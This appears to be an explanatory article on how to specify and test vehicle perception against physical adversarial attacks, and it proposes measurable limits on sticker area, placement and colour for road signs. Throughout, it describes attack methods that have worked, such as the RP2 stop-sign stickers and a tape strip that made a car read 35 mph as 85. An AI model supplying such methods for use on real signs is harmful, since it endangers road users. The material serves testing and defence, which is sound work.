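# Turning physical attacker capabilities into testable limits for vehicle perception

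## What a perception requirement has to say about the attacker

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor signals into a description of the road, including the positions of other vehicles, the course of the lane and the speed limit. Cars use it for driver assistance, from speed-limit displays to emergency braking, and a driverless car depends on it entirely. Because the sensors take in any light that reaches them, a person can influence the result without touching the vehicle, by putting stickers on a road sign, projecting light onto the sign or aiming a laser at a sensor. To protect against such attackers, a manufacturer or an approval authority has to write a requirement, and a test laboratory has to decide whether a given vehicle meets it.

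### From light to vehicle reaction

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes vehicle vision as a chain from sensing through data processing to perception and inference. Traffic sign recognition (TSR), which detects signs in camera images and reports their type, follows the same order.

The sun, street lamps or the car's headlights illuminate the sign. The sign reflects part of that light, and a lens focuses it on the image sensor, a grid of cells that collect light for a short exposure time. Many sensors have a "rolling shutter", which exposes the rows one shortly after another, so light that flickers fast enough leaves stripes across the picture. Guo and colleagues exploited this in an attack called GhostStripe, which Gupta and Passerone include in their survey. The attack used light-emitting diodes to produce stripes in the camera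 image that people at the roadside could not see.

An image processor in the camera then fills in missing colours, corrects the white balance, suppresses noise and compresses a wide range of brightness into a limited range of numbers. It also adjusts the exposure to suit the whole scene, so the same sticker can produce different pixel values against a bright sky than against dark trees.

Next, the detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, outputs a set of boxes, each with a sign type and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame and may report a sign only after several frames give the same result. Some TSR designs also use spatial memorization, keeping a detected sign in memory until the vehicle has passed it. The vehicle reacts only after these steps, with a symbol on the dashboard,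 a warning, a new set speed or the brakes. An error at an early stage may therefore not affect the vehicle's reaction, since the tracker can discard a single misread frame.

Some vehicles have no such separate stages, because a single AI model covers the whole task from perception to decision. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on these "end-to-end" systems to a UN working group. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarizes the paper's concerns, including limited visibility into the model's decisions and poor reproducibility. A tester of such a vehicle may be able to observe only the vehicle's reaction.

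A lidar adds distance measurements by sending out short laser pulses and timing their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range. A pulse takes about 333 nanoseconds to reach an object 50 m away and return, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. Many thousands of these measurements form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. The lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands beside the road, but it contributes little to reading the number printed there. It does provide a real check on the camera for obstacles, although attackers can target the lidar too. Hallyburton and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Passerone also cover, kept their false lidar data consistent with the camera image and tried this "frustum attack" on five models that combine the two sensors.

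### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, though a person would typically still interpret the input correctly. The attacker can edit the pixel values in an image file (a digital attack) or change the scene that the camera records (a physical attack). A patch is an adversarial example confined to one area, such as a printed sticker on a sign.

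Attacks differ in what they achieve. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object. Hu and colleagues stuck a printed patch on the bonnet of a car, and the widely used detector YOLOv3 no longer found the car. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there. Wang and colleagues used posters on the road surface to make camera-based detectors report obstacles at the posters' position. An attack can also leave the detection in place and change the reading. Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier output 80 km/h. All three examples come from the survey by Gupta and Passerone. The distinction matters for a test plan because the harm differs. A missed stop sign can lead a car into a junction, while a phantom obstacle can make it brake in front of a lorry.

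Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate which change to the image will raise the error most. A transfer attack is designed on one model and used against another whose workings the attacker does not know. It often works less well, but it is closer to what an outsider could do against a production car. Knowledge has no unit of measurement, so a requirement has to state it in words alongside the physical limits. Two laboratories that apply stickers of the same size will get different results if one designed its pattern on the vehicle's own model and the other on a public model.

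### How large a sign is in the image

A sticker can only affect the detector through the pixels it covers, and the number of those pixels follows from simple geometry. In a pinhole camera, light from the object passes through a single point and falls on a sensor behind it. The object and the point form one triangle; the image and the point form a smaller one of the same shape. Since the sides of similar triangles are in proportion,

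image width ÷ focal length = object width ÷ distance,

where the focal length is the distance from the point to the sensor. Dividing the image width and the focal length by the size of one pixel turns both into pixel counts, and rearranging gives

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance.

A lens with a focal length of 6 mm in front of pixels 3 micrometres wide has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A sign 0.75 m wide is then 2,000 × 0.75 ÷ 50 = 30 pixels wide in the image at 50 m, 15 at 100 m and 60 at 25 m. A sticker 10 cm wide on the same sign is only 4 pixels wide at 50 m, too few to show fine patterns.

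An object's "pixels on target" is its width in the camera image at a given distance and angle. This figure carries over from one vehicle to another far better than distance does. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an image 1,920 pixels wide has a field of view of about 51 degrees. With a 100-degree lens, the focal length drops to roughly 800 pixels, and the sign at 50 m shrinks from 30 pixels to 12. A requirement that specifies 50 m but not the camera therefore sets quite different tests for the two lenses. The formula assumes that the sign squarely faces the camera and that the lens has no distortion. Wide-angle lenses depart from the formula towards the edge of the image, where roadside signs appear just before the car passes them.

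### Why "robust to adversarial attack" cannot be tested

A specification that says only "The system shall be robust to adversarial attack" leaves the laboratory to choose the attack, and that choice decides the outcome. A laboratory that uses a small, badly designed sticker will pass nearly every vehicle, while one that pulls a sack over the sign will fail every vehicle that relies on its camera, because the sack hides the information the camera needs. Both laboratories have followed the specification. Read literally, it covers every possible attack, so no finite series of tests can show that a vehicle meets it, and the sack test alone shows that vehicles relying on their cameras don't.

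The word "robust" is just as vague. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 2.9 seconds to drive from 50 m to 10 m before a sign, and a camera that takes 30 frames per second records about 86 frames in that time. Suppose the detector misreads 17 of them. If each frame is a trial, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect) is about 20 per cent. If the whole pass is one trial, the result depends on the tracker: scattered errors may be filtered out, while 17 wrong frames in a row may well put the wrong limit on the dashboard. Measuring whether the car then speeds up would give yet another success rate. The specification therefore has to define what counts as a trial and state the highest success rate it allows.

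The laboratory needs a set of threat parameters. A threat parameter is a measurable physical quantity, with a unit and a bound, that limits the attacks a requirement covers. The following table lists the six things a threat parameter must have to be usable in a test, with invented values for stickers on a round sign 0.75 m across.

| Element | What it settles | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the attacker may change | Total area of stickers on the sign face |
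| Unit | How to express it | Square centimetres |
| Bound | Where the vehicle's obligation ends | At most 440 cm², a tenth of the sign face |
| Measuring instrument | How the laboratory checks the set-up | Steel rule, or a photograph with a scale |
| Tolerance | How far two set-ups may differ | ± 10 cm² |
| Reason for the bound | Why this value and not another | The area one person can cover in a minute |

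The choice of quantity and instrument determines which attackers a limit covers. Illuminance, measured in lux, is the visible light falling on a surface, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. A lux meter pointed at an infrared laser therefore shows almost nothing, however strongly the beam affects an infrared-sensitive camera. A limit in lux would not restrict an attacker using that laser. Irradiance, the optical power per square metre at any wavelength, is the right quantity in this case, and measuring it requires a different instrument.

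The tolerance on sticker size determines whether a result near the bound is meaningful. If an attack begins to work at around 440 cm², a laboratory that cuts its stickers slightly too large will fail a vehicle that another laboratory passes.

The requirement also has to state the reason for its bound. Otherwise the bound is arbitrary, and a manufacturer can bargain it down until the vehicle passes. A stated reason lets the parties argue about facts, such as how much a person can stick on a sign in a minute, and revise the number when equipment becomes cheaper. The reason is the hardest of the six items to supply because it requires a judgement about people rather than a measurement.

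A bound also does not specify which values the laboratory should test. More sticker area usually helps the attacker, so testing at the limit makes sense. The effect of distance is less predictable. A pattern may work at 20 m and fail at both 10 m and 40 m, so the laboratory has to test at steps across the range.

### What the rules require

Three documents are relevant to manipulated sensor input in road vehicles. The oldest is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the cybersecurity rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in the version in force since January 2025. Manufacturers must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type and must consider the threats in Annex 5. Two of these threats concern sensors. One is "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". The other is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet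 against a sensor on the gearbox.

Neither entry mentions road signs, and their countermeasures are poorly suited to attacks on signs. The annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access to counter interference, and measures against unauthorized access to counter physical manipulation, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign needs no access to the vehicle. Elsewhere, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources to counter falsified driving data. This is more relevant, but the frustum attack was designed to defeat this defence. The annex's list is a minimum, and manufacturers must also consider "other relevant threats", so the risk assessment can include a sign attack. However, the annex sets no numerical physical limit for either sensor entry or its countermeasures.

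A figure for sticker area or laser power could enter the approval procedure at two points. First, the authority tests a sample of the measures that the manufacturer has documented, focusing on high risks, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own testing was not "appropriate and sufficient". Second, authorities must inform one another of the minimum performance levels they apply. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that the regulation maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that many manufacturers use for the risk assessment.

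The UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185, which deals with automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027. Under the treaty, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

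The regulation applies to vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves, at least under certain conditions. It does not cover a speed-limit reader in an ordinary car with driver assistance. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must show the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does so in a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence, which the authority reviews. That account mentions cybersecurity only as a general capability. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.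 Neither account mentions a numerical limit on physical attacks, and such a limit would not fit that approach. Assessment is unsettled in other respects too. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a paper the United Kingdom submitted in September 2026, which points out requirements in the regulation that have no specific assessment provision.

The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is guidance on safety rather than security. It addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components, and its scope statement does not mention attackers. It has a clause on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", but according to the introduction, detailed requirements on process or product characteristics are not possible because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast.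 ISO instead offers principles for a safety argument specific to each project.

That is a fair reason not to write one sticker size into a standard for all vehicles, but the engineer who has to complete the argument for a particular car still needs a figure to give the laboratory. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT have worked on audit requirements for this purpose, but under the UN rules the vehicle's manufacturer will usually propose the first number.

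## Why pixel-norm budgets do not describe physical attackers

A manufacturer looking for that first number will soon come across 8/255 in the research literature. This is a pixel-norm budget, a limit on how far an attacker may change the numbers in a digital image. Image files usually record brightness in whole steps from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, describe it as the established limit for invisible changes to CIFAR-10, a popular collection of very small test images. The budget limits changes to numbers inside a computer, which a person with a sticker does not edit, so it does not describe a physical attacker even though its unit and bound make it look like a threat parameter.

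### Three norms and one small sign

A norm turns all the changes to an image into one figure for their overall size. Let δ be the list of changes, with one entry per pixel: the new value minus the old one. Researchers mostly use three norms:

L0 = number of entries in δ that are not zero

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ = largest entry in δ, ignoring plus and minus signs

L0 counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with one dimension per pixel. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the size of the largest change to any pixel. The general form is Lp = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where a higher p gives more weight to the largest changes. An attack under a budget ε searches for the δ with norm at most ε that raises the model's error most.

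A square white sign 0.75 m wide has a black vertical bar in the middle. At 50 m, the camera from the earlier example records the sign as 30 × 30 pixels, or 900 in all. The white areas have a pixel value of 200, and the bar, 10 pixels wide and 20 high, has a value of 20. To simplify the arithmetic, the image is greyscale and the surroundings are as light as the sign's white areas.

Faint noise raises or lowers each of the 900 pixels by 8, so L2 is √(900 × 8²) = 240. A black sticker 10 cm square covers 4 × 4 white pixels and darkens each by 180, so L2 is √(16 × 180²) = 720. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black along one edge of the bar and 20 black pixels white along the other, so L2 is √(40 × 180²) ≈ 1,138.

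| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What it takes on the road | What a person notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 900 | 240 | 8 | An overlay for the whole sign, printed in exact shades | Slight grain at most |
| Black sticker | 16 | 720 | 180 | A few seconds at the sign | A black square |
| One-pixel shift | 40 | 1,138 | 180 | Nothing: the car drifts 2.5 cm sideways | Nothing |

By L2, the shift is the largest change, followed by the sticker and then the noise, which is the reverse of their order by attacker effort. By L∞, the shift and the sticker are equal. By L0, the sticker is the smallest of the three, although it is the only one a driver would see. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the noise but excludes the sticker, which exceeds the budget more than twentyfold. Raising the budget to 180/255 would allow the sticker, but it would also allow the attacker to paint out the entire bar,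 making the sign unreadable to people too.

L0 comes closest to a physical quantity. The sticker covers 16 of the sign's 900 pixels, or 1.8 per cent, which is also its patch area ratio (the area of the stickers divided by the area of the sign face). But an L0 limit of 16 also allows 16 separate specks anywhere on the sign. The sticker covers 16 pixels only at 50 m. At 25 m it covers 64, and its L2 doubles to 1,440.

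Experiments with people confirm that pixel norms match human perception poorly. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected ratings of adversarial images and concluded that L0, L2 and L∞ do not correlate with human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on just-noticeable differences. The p = 3 norm came closest to matching human perception, but its results still varied considerably.

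Choosing a better value of ε would not solve this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rose hip photograph altered in several ways, all with an L∞ of 240/255. The photograph still showed a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change in saturation, but another change of the same size turned it into an image of something else. The paper's alternative measure is based on the direction of a change as well as its size, and on how far it moves the image towards another class. This separates harmless blur from a real change of content much better than L∞ does. But the measure is still computed from pixel values, so it does not give a test laboratory a physical quantity to measure on the sign.

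### Would an attacker choose a small change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attacker the norm limits were supposed to represent. They found much the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by up to ε. In place of this single rule they distinguished five "action spaces", according to what the attacker is free to do:

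- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given image, and people must not be able to detect any change.
- Content-preserving perturbation: any change to the given image will do if the content survives. On a speed-limit sign, drivers would still have to read the same number.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make something new, provided that it looks genuine to people.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make anything that carries a particular content, as a spam email has to carry its advertisement.
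- Unconstrained input: the attacker may present anything at all.

Small norm budgets best fit attacks whose changes must be imperceptible, and Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of such a requirement among real products. They acknowledged that subtlety can help an attacker by providing deniability and possibly delaying discovery. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one.

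Gilmer and colleagues criticised the field's favourite example, an attack on a stop sign. Someone who wants driverless cars to crash at a junction can scratch the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any model. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists invisible changes better but misreads unaltered signs more often. They reproduced a calculation of this trade-off for one defence, which beat the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. That calculation did not concern road signs, but the share of signs under attack is presumably much lower.

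They also tested whether robustness within a norm carries over to visible changes. They used the best available defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which had been trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Changing only background pixels, which left every digit readable, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a single straight line across the image at a random angle also often fooled the model. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model, and half of these attacks succeeded within six tries. Such a line resembles a strip of tape on a sign far more than faint noise does.

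Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the overall frequency of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and reuse it against other models. He also defended research on small changes as basic research that may prove useful later.

The fact that an attacker could knock a sign down is a weaker argument against a vehicle requirement than against the research habit of using pixel-norm budgets. A fallen sign also misleads human drivers, and somebody will probably report it. A sign that people can still read despite a few stickers may stay up for weeks, and every car with the same model may misread it. A requirement can usefully cover attacks that visibly alter a sign without destroying it, but the limits have to come from what people can do at the roadside.

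### What the camera does to a budget

A pixel-norm budget limits changes to the numbers that enter the model, but a sticker changes the light that reaches the lens. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 77 papers on camera security and robustness, describes the processing in between. Several of the processing steps change the size of the perturbation, and they affect faint and strong patterns differently.

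The camera first sets its exposure, which changes how far apart pixel values are. If a camera with a linear response halves its exposure, the difference between the white sign and the black sticker falls from 180 steps to 90, and a print designed to shift each pixel by 8 shifts it by only 4. Exposure varies with the scene, so the same print has no fixed ε. The camera then compresses the brightness range, which shrinks some differences more than others.

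Because of the sensor's colour filter, a change at one pixel spreads to its neighbours. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four cells has two green filters, one red and one blue. Each cell measures only one colour, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. A physical attacker therefore cannot set a pixel's three colour values independently, although attacks on image files assume this is possible. Some automotive sensors use clear cells in place of certain colours, so cameras on two cars can record different colour values for the same ink.

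Resizing affects fine patterns most. If the processor halves the picture's width and height by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, noise that alternates between +8 and −8 in a chessboard pattern disappears, and random noise of that size falls by about half. The sticker, if it lines up with the blocks, shrinks from four pixels across to two but keeps its full contrast of 180. Lossy compression also tends to discard fine, faint detail. The camera therefore weakens noise that is within a budget of 8/255 but leaves the sticker, which exceeds that budget, largely intact.

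Kamal and colleagues measured how printing and scanning affect attacks on ballot papers. They trained four models to tell filled bubbles from empty ones, attacked them under several norms, and printed and scanned 144,000 of the resulting images. They set the L∞ limit at 16/255 after a panel of six election security experts judged by majority vote which levels of noise were imperceptible. On the digital files, this attack reduced two neural networks to 0 per cent accuracy. After printing and scanning, both returned to 100 per cent, while the other two models remained vulnerable, with accuracies of 54 and 58 per cent. L2 and L∞ attacks did the most damage digitally, but after printing, an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all changes, was the most effective against three of the four models.

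A flat sheet in an office scanner is a much easier case than a sign in the rain, but the researchers also cleaned the scans with a denoising network, which may explain part of the recovery. The digital scores did not show which models would fail on printed images.

A manufacturer also cannot count on the camera as a defence. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) presents attacks that take the image processor and the lens into account. On recent automotive hardware, they produced the attacker's chosen error more than 90 per cent of the time. They could also fool one camera without affecting another that used the same classifier. A norm test on the classifier alone would produce identical results for the two cameras.

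### Two photographs of the same scene

Even without an attack, a camera's pixel values change between pictures of the same scene. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene with a smartphone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. Each camera took four pictures, 30 seconds apart, and comparing each picture with the next gave nine pairs. On average, 78.26 per cent of the pixels differed within a pair. The mean L2 distance was 8,264, and the mean L∞ distance was 74.67, more than nine times the budget of 8. Even the smallest L∞ distance, 33, exceeded that budget, and the largest was 125.

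L∞ reflects only the most-changed pixel out of perhaps millions, and one noisy sensor cell or a tiny movement at a sharp edge can raise it. The typical change is much smaller. For example, in a colour image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, an L2 of 8,264 would correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 3.3 steps per colour value. Random variation is also far less dangerous than a pattern chosen to mislead the model, so the measurement does not show that an attack of 8/255 is harmless.

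It does rule out 8/255 as a limit that a laboratory could check by taking photographs. Two photographs of the same clean sign would probably differ by more than the budget allows. In other experiments, Biton and colleagues compared photographs of objects with printed stickers to photographs of the clean objects. The mean L∞ was 49 and the mean L2 was 6,606, both below the averages for the untouched scene. The scenes were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that norms taken from whole photographs cannot reliably show whether a sticker is there.

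### What norm tests are good for

A norm limit is useful because it defines the attacker's options completely. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that norm limits match real threats poorly, but they value the precision. If a developer promises correct results for every change up to ε, one counterexample refutes the promise.

This precision also makes proofs possible. Suppose a classifier scores the correct sign type 6 points above the next-best type, and its design guarantees that no score moves by more than 0.01 points per unit of L2 distance. The gap can then close by at most 0.02 points per unit, so an attacker needs an L2 distance of at least 6 ÷ 0.02 = 300 to change the result. The faint noise on the example sign has a distance of 240, so neither it nor any other pattern of that size can succeed. Road tests could not prove this, because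 they cannot try every pattern. The proof does not cover the sticker, whose distance is 720. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which is about training classifiers with this kind of guarantee, still lists L∞, L2 and L0 as the usual constraints.

Norm tests are also easy to compare and repeat. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a common benchmark so that researchers could rank models under identical limits. A manufacturer can similarly compare successive versions of its own software by running the same attack on the same stored images after every update, without printing anything or closing a road. A sudden fall in accuracy shows that the new version is more fragile.

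Researchers disagree about how well norm results predict robustness on the road. *RobustBench* calls robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that a model which fails within the norm will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. The two networks that recovered when the noise was printed on paper are a possible counterexample, but their attackers had not designed the noise to survive printing, and a more careful attacker might have succeeded. A failed norm test is therefore a good reason to test a model physically, but it does not prove that a sticker will fool it.

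Passing a pixel-norm test is even weaker evidence of robustness to stickers. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) redesigned traffic signs to make them harder to attack, and treated digital and physical attackers separately. They set L∞ limits for digital attackers, but let physical attackers use any pixel values within a patch covering about 5 per cent of the image. They knew of no defence that protected a model against both at once. Some papers on physical attacks nevertheless combine the two kinds of limit. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses both a pixel budget of 16/255 and a patch size.

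A requirement should use a pixel-norm test to measure the model rather than to describe an attacker. A usable clause, with invented values, might read: "On 5,000 stored sign images from the vehicle's own camera, the classifier shall keep at least 90 per cent accuracy under the named L∞ attack at 8/255, and no software release shall score more than two percentage points below the previous one." The clause specifies the images, the attack and the point in the processing chain where the budget applies, so a second laboratory with the same files and model can check the result.

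The clause would not describe an attacker inside the vehicle either. Kühr and colleagues include an attack that feeds false image data into the connection between the camera and its processor. Someone with that access can replace the whole image, so they are not limited to changing each pixel by 8 steps.

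## Size, number and placement of stickers on signs

A passive sticker emits no light and does not change once the attacker has put it up. Stickers are the easiest roadside attack to express in threat parameters because a laboratory can describe them with a ruler, a colour meter and a drawing of the sign. The table lists six quantities that an attacker can vary, with invented bounds for an octagonal stop sign 0.76 m wide.

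| Parameter | Unit | Illustrative bound | Reason for limiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | Per cent of the sign face, and cm² | 10 per cent, and 480 cm² | More area replaces more of the sign's own content |
| Number of pieces | Count | 4 | Separate pieces can alter several parts of the sign at once |
| Smallest printed feature | Millimetres | 10 mm | Cameras blur finer detail at normal reading distances |
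| Allowed zone | Areas marked on a drawing | Border and background, not the letters | The same sticker has different effects in different places |
| Colours | Measured colour values | Those of a named printer and film | Printers cannot reproduce every colour in an image file |
| Surface finish | Gloss units | At most 10 (matt) | Shiny film reflects the sky and changes with the viewing angle |

A sign has a border, a background and a symbol, which may be a word, a number or a pictogram. Stickers on the symbol can change what people read as well as what the vehicle detects. Stickers on the border, such as the edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), alter the sign's outline. An attacker can also fix a printed plate to the same post without touching the sign. The patch area ratio is then zero, so a requirement that covers such plates needs a separate limit on plate area in square centimetres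 and a maximum distance from the sign.

Researchers often use a "non-printability score" for colours, which *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes as a measure of how far a pattern's colours are from a list of printable ones. Attackers keep the score low while designing a pattern so that it survives printing. A laboratory can measure the finished sticker instead. The colour and finish limits in the table exclude fluorescent and retroreflective films, whose appearance depends strongly on the light that reaches them.

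### Why area needs two units

A regular octagon that measures w between opposite sides has an area of 2(√2 − 1)w², or about 0.83w². A stop sign 0.76 m wide therefore has an area of about 0.48 m². A limit of 10 per cent of that area allows about 480 cm² of stickers, which is one square with sides of about 22 cm or four squares with sides of about 11 cm.

The percentage of a sign that a sticker covers gives the sticker's physical size only if the sign's size is known. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) point out in *REAP*, a benchmark for patch attacks on road signs, that American stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. A sticker 10 inches (25.4 cm) square covers 21 per cent of the smallest, 9 per cent of the middle size and 5 per cent of the largest. Because sign sizes vary so much, Hingun and colleagues specify patch sizes in inches, which they consider more useful for estimating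 the threat than pixels or a share of the sign.

The percentage shows how much of the sign remains for the camera and the driver to read. The area in square centimetres determines how much material the attacker must carry and stick down, and how many pixels the sticker fills at a given distance. On a 48-inch stop sign, a 10 per cent limit would allow 1,230 cm², more than two and a half times as much as on the 0.76 m sign. If a requirement applies the stricter of the two limits, the percentage prevents small signs from being covered over, and the absolute limit keeps the attacker's effort the same on large ones.

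### From area to pixels

For the example camera, with its focal length of 2,000 pixels, the 22 cm square has the following size in the image.

| Distance | Width of the square | Pixels filled | Sign surface per pixel | Smallest useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 22 pixels | about 480 | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| 50 m | 9 pixels | about 77 | 2.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 100 m | 4 pixels | about 19 | 5 cm | 10 cm |

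Each pixel averages the light from its patch of the sign, so black and white stripes narrower than a pixel merge into grey. The last column allows two pixels per feature because the edges of a printed pattern rarely line up with the pixel grid and the colour filter spreads each change to neighbouring pixels. The square therefore fits about 11 × 11 separate features at 20 m, 4 × 4 at 50 m and 2 × 2 at 100 m. With the 100-degree lens, the square is less than 4 pixels wide at 50 m.

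An attacker who wants to mislead the car from far away can therefore use only a few coarse blocks, however good the printer is. The limit on the smallest feature should be based on the shortest distance at which a reading still matters. The 10 mm limit in the first table is the width that one pixel covers at 20 m. If the car can still correct its reading at 10 m, the laboratory has to allow features of 5 mm, and a camera with a longer focal length would need an even lower limit. Finer print can still do some harm by changing the average shade, but a plain grey sticker would do the same.

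### Black and white stickers on a stop sign

Much of the later work builds on Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used it to make two classifiers misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack was white-box, and the researchers had trained both models themselves. LISA-CNN classified 17 types of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs plus the American stop sign, reached 95.7 per cent.

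RP2 uses a mask to define where the pattern may change the sign. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected the result. They first let the pattern use the entire sign face, under a norm that favours few changes, to find the areas where the classifier was weakest. They then limited the stickers to those areas.

The laboratory tests used photographs of a 0.76 m stop sign taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 m away. Each photograph was one trial, which succeeded only if the classifier identified the sign as the speed limit the attacker had chosen. Against LISA-CNN, a printed poster with faint changes across the whole sign succeeded in all 15 trials, as did black and white stickers that looked like abstract art. Stickers arranged as graffiti succeeded in 10. Against GTSRB-CNN, a similar set of abstract stickers succeeded in 12 of 15 trials.

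In the road test, the sign was filmed from a car that started about 76 m away and drove at up to 32 km/h, and every tenth frame was evaluated. The poster misled LISA-CNN in all the evaluated frames, and the abstract stickers misled it in 84.8 per cent of them. The stickers misled GTSRB-CNN in 87.5 per cent of the evaluated frames.

These figures overstate the danger to a complete vehicle. The researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so no detector had to find it. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN, although they produced some wrong answer 90 and 100 per cent of the time. A tracker might also have changed the outcome. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which measured attacks on commercial systems, found that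 spatial memorization was common. A hiding attack on such a system has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign, so one that worked in 85 per cent of frames would probably fail.

The stickers in this line of work were also large. Hingun and colleagues compare the stickers in a follow-up to RP2, which targeted detectors, with their own largest setting of two 10 by 20 inch strips. Two such strips would cover 54 per cent of the face of a 0.76 m stop sign.

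### Position can matter more than area

The Register (2020) reported that researchers at the security company McAfee misled a production car with far less material, by putting a strip of black electrical tape about 5 cm long on a 35 mph sign. The camera of a 2016 Tesla Model X, which used a Mobileye chip, read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to speed up. If the tape had the usual width of 19 mm, it covered less than 10 cm², or about 0.3 per cent of the smallest rectangular sign in REAP.

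The tape worked because of its position on the sign. According to Gizmodo Australia, the researchers began with several stickers that partly hid the "3" and removed material until they found how little was enough, which was a single strip extending the digit's middle bar. The same strip on the white background would presumably have done nothing, so a limit on sticker area cannot replace a rule about how stickers may alter the symbol. The camera was already old, and Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* noted that newer Teslas no longer used that system, so the result does not describe current cars.

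The sign-redesign study by Shua and colleagues compared patch attacks more systematically, testing several on a classifier for seven European warning and prohibition signs, using only digital images. The RP2 attack rarely worked with the sticker positions its creators had published for stop signs. Shua and colleagues then wrote a version that searched each image for the most damaging position for every sticker. With four stickers, this version beat all the other attacks, including a single patch in the best position, at every total area they tried. A laboratory that tests only one large square may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with the same amount of material.

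A classifier trained on attacked images recognised 67.5 per cent of the signs when four stickers together covered about 5 per cent of the image. Shua and colleagues then redesigned the signs with pictograms and colours that were harder to confuse, and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose to 83.9 per cent under attack and from 95.8 to 97.1 per cent on clean images. With a second type of network, accuracy under attack rose from 45.3 to 69.9 per cent.

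Car manufacturers cannot redesign road signs, but the experiment matters for their testing because the same sticker area disrupts recognition of some sign designs more than others. Results for stop signs therefore do not carry over to speed limit signs, or from one country's signs to another's.

### How success rises with area

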